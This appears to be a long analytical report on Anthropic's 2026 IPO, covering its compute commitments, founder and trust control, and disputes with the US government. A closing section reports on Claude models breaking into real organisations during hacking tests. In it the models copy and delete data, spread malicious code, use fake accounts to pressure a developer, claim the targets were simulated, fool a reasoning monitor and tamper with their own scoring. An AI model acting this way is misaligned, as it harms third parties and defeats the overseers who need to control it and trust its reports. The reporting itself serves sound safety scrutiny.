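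In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave a figure more than twice AllMind's count of announced contracts, though still far below the final total.

In amendments to its filing, Anthropic reported combined purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, including deals from October. These totals exclude payments that are not yet fixed, which Anthropic by then estimated at $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding them brings the figure to as much as $1.08 trillion.

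### What either side can cancel

About $213.8 billion of the commitments come from contracts that depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing or permits, or that include a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that amount falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic therefore has little room to cut its bill in the near term, and the conditions mostly affect capacity it expects later.

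The firm contracts are hard to escape. Some are "take-or-pay", which means that Anthropic pays a minimum whether or not it uses the computers.

SpaceX is the main exception. Either side can cancel Anthropic's two agreements with it on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027. The $900.9 billion seems to include SpaceX's fees only up to about then. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the year to September 2027, Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion to longer-term contracts. The remaining $24 billion is about eight months of SpaceX's full fee, which matches the eight months from the start of October to the end of May. If the total does leave out later fees, most of the "up to $120.5 billion" in the table is spending that Anthropic plans but has not firmly committed to.

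This flexibility is expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second, largely because of $5.0 billion of short-term capacity. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from Customer B, though neither company has confirmed the connection. The SpaceX contract would be the most likely one for Anthropic to drop as its own data centres open.

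SpaceX also has the right to leave, which is a risk for Anthropic because SpaceX develops competing AI models and could take the computers back. PitchBook (2026) estimated before the public filing that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The contract has more than doubled since then, so the cost would probably be higher now.

### What happens if growth slows

One can use the November figures to estimate how badly slower growth would hurt Anthropic, given that many of its customers can cut their spending at short notice.

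In the year to September 2027, $70.7 billion falls due. Anthropic expects a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so if the rest is spread evenly it will pay about $117 billion a year after that first year. Suppose that revenue in the first year is $81.7 billion, the figure on Cape Fear Advisors' slowdown path and about what Anthropic would earn if sales stayed at October's level. Suppose also that staff, marketing and other cash costs take 25% of revenue, slightly less than in the third quarter. The result then depends on growth in the next three years:

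| Yearly growth after September 2027 | Revenue in the year to September 2030 | Cash gained or lost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $82 billion | −$177 billion |
| 30% | $179 billion | −$43 billion |
| 50% | $276 billion | +$76 billion |

Even with no growth, Anthropic could pay its bills until 2030 from the roughly $264 billion of liquidity it had after the IPO. But it would use up more than it raised in the IPO and the private placement, and shareholders would own a much less valuable company. After 2030, the existing commitments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year until 2045.

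The calculation makes the cases with growth look better than they should. A company with more customers needs more computers, so Anthropic would have to keep its SpaceX contract or sign new ones, and the TPU payments that aren't fixed would add to the cost. The calculation also assumes that every conditional contract goes ahead, so the no-growth case might be less bad than it looks.

In Cape Fear Advisors' other scenario, revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace and reaches $193.6 billion in the first year alone. The commitments would then look modest, and a shortage of computers would be the bigger problem. Anthropic told investors that it has underestimated its computing needs before.

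Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a company that buys too little computing power loses customers to its rivals, while one that buys too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat nine times out of ten. Its commitments have since grown more than eightfold. Revenue has grown about as fast, so the policy may still hold, but Anthropic has far more at stake if the forecast is wrong.

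### Suppliers that borrow against Anthropic's promises

Many of the suppliers have to borrow the money to build what they have promised, and lenders accept their contracts with Anthropic as evidence that it will pay rent. Lambda was in talks in September to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, about a third of the value of its contract with Anthropic. Nscale's contract is worth about 23 times its revenue each year. If Anthropic stopped paying, companies like these would probably fail, and their lenders would lose money.

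The suppliers also pose a risk to Anthropic, which added a warning to its November filing that they depend on outside finance and might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. Elon Musk had written on X on 25 October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which gains if smaller rivals cannot borrow, so his post is weak evidence about the market. But the conditions in the Lambda and Nscale contracts show that the parties thought financing might fall through.

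For Google's TPU chips, lenders rely on Broadcom, a stronger company than a young cloud provider. A special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single deal, borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts one such vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Forkast gives $71 billion for these arrangements, which Apollo and Blackstone organised, and mentions a planned follow-on deal of $36 billion. The $71 billion is probably the sum of the two deals.

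Anthropic does not report the vehicle's borrowing as its own debt, but its rent has to cover the loan payments. Broadcom's guarantee makes the loans cheaper because investors rely on Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. Forkast describes the guarantee as a "residual value backstop", a promise to make up the difference if the chips are worth less than expected. AI chips lose value quickly when better ones appear, so Broadcom could owe a large sum just when Anthropic no longer wanted them.

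Contracts for buildings and power create risk for longer than chip leases do. Chips still have some value when a five-year lease ends, so their owner can try to rent them to someone else. A gas plant next to a data centre may have no other customer, yet its builder needs up to 20 years of payments to recover the cost. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre operator's power contract.

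### Is it circular finance?

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invested before the IPO, and seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of stock alongside it. Critics call such arrangements circular. If a chipmaker buys $10 billion of an AI company's shares and the AI company spends the money on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales that it funded itself, which overstates outside demand. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Telecoms equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost both loans and sales when many of those customers collapsed.

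The argument for such investments is that suppliers have long helped customers buy from them, as carmakers do when they lend to drivers. A chipmaker knows the AI business well and may reasonably want shares in a company it expects to grow. The investment also lets Anthropic secure computers earlier than it could with its revenue alone, and the supplier takes on part of the risk. On this view, the arrangement is sound as long as people outside it eventually pay for what the computers produce.

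The amounts support the defenders' case. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by September, by AllMind's count, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, so most of that spending cannot be Amazon's own money coming back. Forlini lists up to $77 billion of further financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon, about 22% of what Anthropic has committed to spend with the three. Adding the whole private placement, including the part from other companies, raises the share only to 29%.

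Anthropic's revenue also comes mostly from customers that are not its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both, but Anthropic's five largest customers together provided only a quarter of its sales. Anthropic has also been short of computers for its existing customers, unlike the telecoms companies of the 1990s, which often built networks before they had users.

Still, some of the deals closely fit the critics' description. Amazon's remaining credit facility opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Amazon lends more as Anthropic becomes able to buy more from it. In the Lambda deal, Nvidia is an investor in Lambda, the cloud company, sells it the chips and was reported to be taking the lease on the data centre. Nvidia then bought shares in Anthropic, the customer whose payments are supposed to support the project.

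Amazon, one of Anthropic's computing suppliers, valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to pay it. A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore reduce Amazon's reported profit even if Anthropic paid every computing bill on time. Before the IPO, Amazon's valuation was partly a matter of judgment. It valued its convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day.

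Broadcom is more exposed than Amazon relative to its size. Anthropic's yearly payments under its contract equal about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, compared with 1.5% for Amazon. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose a major customer, its new shares would fall in value, and it might have to honour its guarantee on the chip debt.

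## Who controls Anthropic now that it is listed?

Two small groups control Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees, elects four of the seven directors. IPO investors therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose a majority of the board. The founders have the stronger position because two of them run the company and they can apparently overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them.

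The founders gained their voting majority only with the listing. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders in September to approve a special class of stock for the founders. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and private investors elected a third through their preferred stock, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Shareholders now fill all three seats by general vote, and the founders hold a majority of those votes.

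### The five share classes

The cover of Anthropic's S-1 sets out the main rights of each share class. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports when the founders' share ends, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains how employees can lose theirs.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion and expiry |
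|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Not convertible |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
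| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | Lost if the holder joins a rival |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it makes no sense to add the founders' 50.1% to the trust's four seats, because they belong to separate votes. The founders have no vote on the trust's four directors, and the trust has no vote on the other three.

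Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they hold non-voting Class N shares. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would get votes, but only from the 49.9% that all Class A holders share. The founders would keep their 50.1%, which new share issues cannot dilute either.

### How seven founders cast one vote

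A company called the Founder LLC owns the single Class F share. Its first members are Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. A majority of members must agree on how to vote the share, so while all seven remain, any four can cast the full 50.1%.

If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three on a proposal. If Class A holders vote 70% against it, the Class F votes also go 70% against, and the proposal fails by 70 to 30. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the Class A holders, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their disagreements first.

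The co-founders would still have some power in a deadlock, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, as Lichtenberg reports. Together they own between an eighth and a fifth of the class, depending on which count of Anthropic's shares is used. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which have given him irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo.

The Class F share has no fixed end date. It disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days, which could take decades because all seven founders are still members. Control could become more concentrated before then, since two members could cast 50.1% of the votes if only three remained.

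Once the share is gone, Class A holders will decide the general vote. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so about a third of the directors will face election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, notes that companies once used such staggered boards to deter hostile takeovers and that large American companies have mostly given them up. With seven directors, a hostile buyer would normally need two annual elections to win four seats. But such a buyer could not win a majority while the trust chooses four directors, so the staggered terms will matter most if the trust has also lost its power.

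### Control without the wealth

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Dario Amodei owns about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. At the IPO price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The seven founders together held 9% of the company on the fully diluted count, worth about $140 billion.

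Founders of technology companies often keep control through stock with ten votes a share. This would barely have kept Anthropic's founders in control. If they owned 9.3% of the stock, with ten votes a share to everyone else's one, they would have just over half the votes. They would lose that majority if they sold or gave away more than a small part of their holding.

Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. If that applies to the shares they hold now, they would together keep about 1.9% of the company. Ten-vote stock would then give them only 16% of the votes, but with Class F they keep 50.1%. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes.

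Anthropic itself has a charitable vehicle, the Public Benefit Fund, to which it gave roughly a twentieth of its stock in the form of 846.8 million Class N shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, compared with about $112 billion for the founders' pledges. The founders have pledged their own shares and still have most of them to give, while the fund already has its shares, which reduce every investor's portion of the company. Because the fund holds Class N stock, it gives nobody extra votes in general shareholder matters.

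The pledges make founder control easier to defend in one respect, since people who intend to give most of their money away have less reason to use their power to get richer. The pledges also make the founders less sensitive to losses. A decision that cost shareholders $10 billion would cost the seven founders about $930 million together today, and less than $190 million once they had donated 80% of their stock. They would then lose little of their own money whether they turned down a profitable but dangerous project or wasted other shareholders' money.

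### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public purpose. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their power comes almost entirely from one Class T share, which lets them elect and remove four directors. They have had the right to choose four directors since February 2026, under the charter that applied before the listing.

There are five places on the trust, and four trustees were serving when Anthropic published its final prospectus:

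- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

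*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) made Stubbs's appointment public on 21 October, five days before the S-1.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Shareholders have no vote on trustees, which protects the trust from investors who want faster profits but also makes it hard for anyone outside the trust to replace a weak trustee.

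The trust has a majority of four seats on the seven-seat board, but according to Zinner it needs an additional approval to fill one of the four, so it can choose only three directors on its own. How much this weakens the trust's majority depends on who gives the approval and on what grounds they can refuse.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive normally broke ties, as loops explains, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, so it is fair to criticize them for leaving it empty for five months.

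Under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily operations or strategy, according to Popular AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal story, however, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both accounts can be right if the trust acts through its directors. The pre-IPO charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trustees could then press their directors to block the step, or replace directors who refused.

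### Two votes, step by step

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) says that "no one will be able to outvote" the seven founders. For example, suppose a pension fund thinks Anthropic spends too much on computing and nominates a candidate for one of the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The board supports another candidate, and five of the seven founders agree with the board. The Founder LLC then casts 50.1% of the votes for the board's candidate. The pension fund's candidate would lose even with the support of every Class A holder, because together they have only 49.9% of the votes.

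The pension fund's candidate could win only with the support of most of the founders or after a deadlock among them. The new director would have one of the board's seven votes.

It is harder for the founders to change the trust's powers, for example by having it elect two directors instead of four. Under Delaware law, the board normally has to approve a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. The trust chose most of the board and can remove the directors it chose, so it can resist the change at this stage.

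If the proposal reaches a shareholder vote, 50.1% is not enough by itself. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock a separate vote on any change that would take away its special powers. The pre-IPO charter also required the trust's consent, as well as a supermajority of several other classes, to convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares. But loops suspected that the trust agreement, then secret, gave shareholders another way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic published the agreement as an exhibit to the S-1 less than three weeks later.

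After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees therefore need their own voting class, Class E, which carries no economic rights and lets them vote only on specified protections, not on ordinary business. In a dispute over the trust's powers, four founders could commit the Class F share but would also need to win the employees' vote. Ordinary public shareholders would have little influence on the outcome.

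The employees are an obstacle to the founders, but perhaps not a reliable one. Many of them presumably joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and they could refuse to weaken the trust. But they also work for the founders and own shares whose value a cautious trust might reduce. At OpenAI, the staff revolted when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Investors also applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). If Anthropic's trust ever tried to remove a popular chief executive, the employees might well vote to curb the trust.

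### What a public benefit corporation has to balance

As a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The law requires directors to balance these interests but does not fix how much weight each one gets. Suppose the board delays a powerful model by three months for safety tests and loses $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary company would have to defend the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors could also defend it as good for the public. They could defend releasing the model on time, too, by arguing that its benefits to customers and patients outweighed the danger. A court would probably accept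 either decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act plainly unreasonably.

PBC status therefore allows Anthropic to be cautious but rarely requires it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, finds this kind of "wiggle room" in the IPO filing.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to have a minimum holding. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion at its May valuation, so before the IPO only its largest investors could have sued. At the 3 December share price, a group with about 16,500 shares could sue.

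In this way, the listing made Anthropic easier to hold to account. An investor who thought Anthropic was neglecting either safety or profits could now sue, but would not win easily because directors have so much freedom. People who own no shares cannot sue under this duty, even if the directors must consider their interests. Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit, but does not require an outside audit of the report.

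Anthropic has said in the past that it can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Enforcement would help if the trustees broke their own rules, but not if they made poor choices within them.

### The Nasdaq rules that Anthropic may skip

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half the voting power to elect directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, an independent compensation committee, or independent directors in charge of nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee.

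Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating and governance committee. She therefore helps choose candidates for the seats whose election the founders already control. An independent committee could have given the board some distance from the founders when it looked for new directors. The trust also notifies the committee before appointing a new trustee, so she would learn of the choice in advance and could object privately, though the notice gives her no veto.

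Even with the exemption, the Amodeis were the only Anthropic executives among the six directors in early October. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

### Is founder control good for investors?

Data on earlier IPOs seem to support the founders. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The data, which Lichtenberg reports, go back to 1980.

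This does not show that unequal votes made the companies perform better. Founders can demand special shares most easily when investors are eager to buy, which tends to be when a company already has excellent prospects, and those prospects may explain much of its later success. Three years is also too short to test the main worry about founder control, which is that founders will lose touch with the business or fall out with one another long after the IPO, when shareholders still cannot replace them.

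The earlier cases also don't match Anthropic closely. A typical founder with supervoting shares owns a large stake too, and loses money when the stock falls. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, they will have half the votes with a very small stake. They also share power with a trust that chooses most of the board, a kind of body few listed companies have.

Investors have become used to unequal voting rights. According to Ritter's figures, 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had multiple share classes, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. Anthropic told buyers plainly that they would not have control, and they ordered enough shares for it to set the price above the range. IPO buyers accepted these terms, but many index fund investors will own the stock without having made that choice.

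### Could the trust stop a dangerous release?

Critics who care mainly about AI safety ask whether anyone could stop the founders from releasing a model that was too dangerous. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the S-1 does not seem to give the board an explicit mandate to decide on such releases. In practice, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to intervene, or replace them first, which could take longer than a product launch allows.

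OpenAI's formal rules on control are clearer. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms both powers. Anthropic's trust chooses only four of seven directors and has no such power over releases.

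But OpenAI's overseers are less separate from the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its board and have no stake in the company's profits. On balance, OpenAI's overseers have more formal power to stop a release, but Anthropic's have less reason to hold back from using the power they have.

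The trustees' independence has limits too. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who then began appointing later ones. Frazier called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he also considers the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance. The law professor Gadinis argues in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

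Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but objects that its trustees lack the expertise to make it an AI safety body, and he expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. His point about expertise is hard to dispute. Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, yet the four trustees made their careers in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. The members of the board's safety and risk committee also lack this background. They are Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was once a trustee, but he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

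In the trust's defence, its main job is to choose directors and judge their performance, which calls for experience of running and overseeing institutions. Bernanke and Fontaine have plenty of that experience, and Stubbs has advised the government on technical risks. Trustees can also ask specialists for advice. But a trust without its own AI safety expert would find it difficult to recognise when the company's specialists are wrong. The trustees could fix this by giving the fifth seat to such an expert, which requires no vote by the founders or the shareholders.

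## Which safety incidents and government disputes accompanied the IPO?

Anthropic went public while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and investigating why its models had broken into other organisations' computers. In June, the government had also forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Anthropic had to explain the risks to investors in its prospectus, which they could later use against it in court.

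### The June export-control order

On 12 June, eleven days after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw the two models. The models returned on 1 July. Export controls normally require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad, so using them to take a product off the market is unusual. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government now licenses new models in practice.

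Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that each day proved his department right to have dropped Anthropic three months earlier. The department announced on the Monday that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, said there was definitely regulatory risk.

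The withdrawal covered the last 19 days of the second quarter, but Anthropic still more than doubled its revenue that quarter and made its only operating profit. Many customers may have switched to older Claude models. A repeat would cost more because the company has grown. At the third quarter's pace, losing 25% of sales for 19 days would cost Anthropic almost $900 million.

### The fight with the Pentagon

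The conflict with Hegseth's department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over two restrictions in Anthropic's contracts. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount what followed. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's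 technology.

Congress wrote the supply-chain risk laws mainly to deal with suppliers that might sabotage government systems or spy on them. Two of these laws were used against Anthropic, so the company challenged the government's actions in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It upheld that designation by two votes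 to one on 25 September.

The judges in Washington disagreed about whether a supplier's openly declared restriction can be a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered necessary and permitted (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

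The majority's worry is real, because an army needs reliable software, and a supplier that controls how a model behaves has power over whoever depends on it. But a buyer with that worry can choose another supplier. The designation goes further by barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which is harder to justify against a company that announced its limits in advance.

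On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast without a count of those in which the court declined to step in.

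Morse wrote on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's first trade, so IPO investors had bought shares without knowing how the case would end. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remained in force.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during "capture the flag" exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They are one way Anthropic measures how well a model can hack before releasing it. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open,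 and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had noticed.

Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The search missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case among them. It made that case public on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

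| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
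| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Argued repeatedly that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents between July and September. At first it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's conduct and what its developers intend. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and the company took this as evidence that Claude believed it. In September it withdrew that claim and attributed the attacks to two faults in the models. Their reasoning was biased, which led them to read evidence in whatever way let them continue,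 and they were reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

The new explanation rests on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the same computer outputs to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the model in the incident could have done so too if it had not been committed to the task.

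When researchers restarted the research model in the experiments, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. This result also undercut the "cautious optimism" that Anthropic had expressed in its July account because the model, its newest, had stopped on its own.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training may explain the difference. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case involving Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a test, and the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree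 Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why later models did better. Instead of better training, the explanation may be that the newer models more often realise they are being tested.

If the newer models improved because they recognized tests, they could behave worse in real use than the 30% figure suggests. They could also behave better, because in Anthropic's simulation they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

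Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its public models, as is normal when testing hacking ability. The company said the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks. The Mythos 5 case showed a serious weakness in another method that AI companies use to supervise their models, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards. The monitor would have missed the case because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation.

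In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It had also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It added a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers must now word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.

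The company suspected that flawed training tasks were part of the cause. In the spring it had found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. To test the idea, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The experiment showed that flawed training can cause such behavior, but not that it did in this case. The September assessment found no single root cause, and biased reasoning had not become more common during training.

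Apart from AISI's case, the public account of these incidents comes from Anthropic itself. The company found the cases, published them and publicly corrected itself, which counts in its favour. It also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to the records and allows employees to share confidential information.

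### Warnings from inside the company

In early September, Anthropic's safety record became part of the news coverage of its IPO. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined from OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly backed him. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

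Anthropic responded by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. The tests mostly concern existing models, and Hubinger and the company agreed about those. Coxon's complaint was about the systems Anthropic intends to build next, which passing today's tests does little to address. Only the policy's provision for slowing development addresses that complaint, and its value depends on whether Anthropic would slow down when rivals did not.

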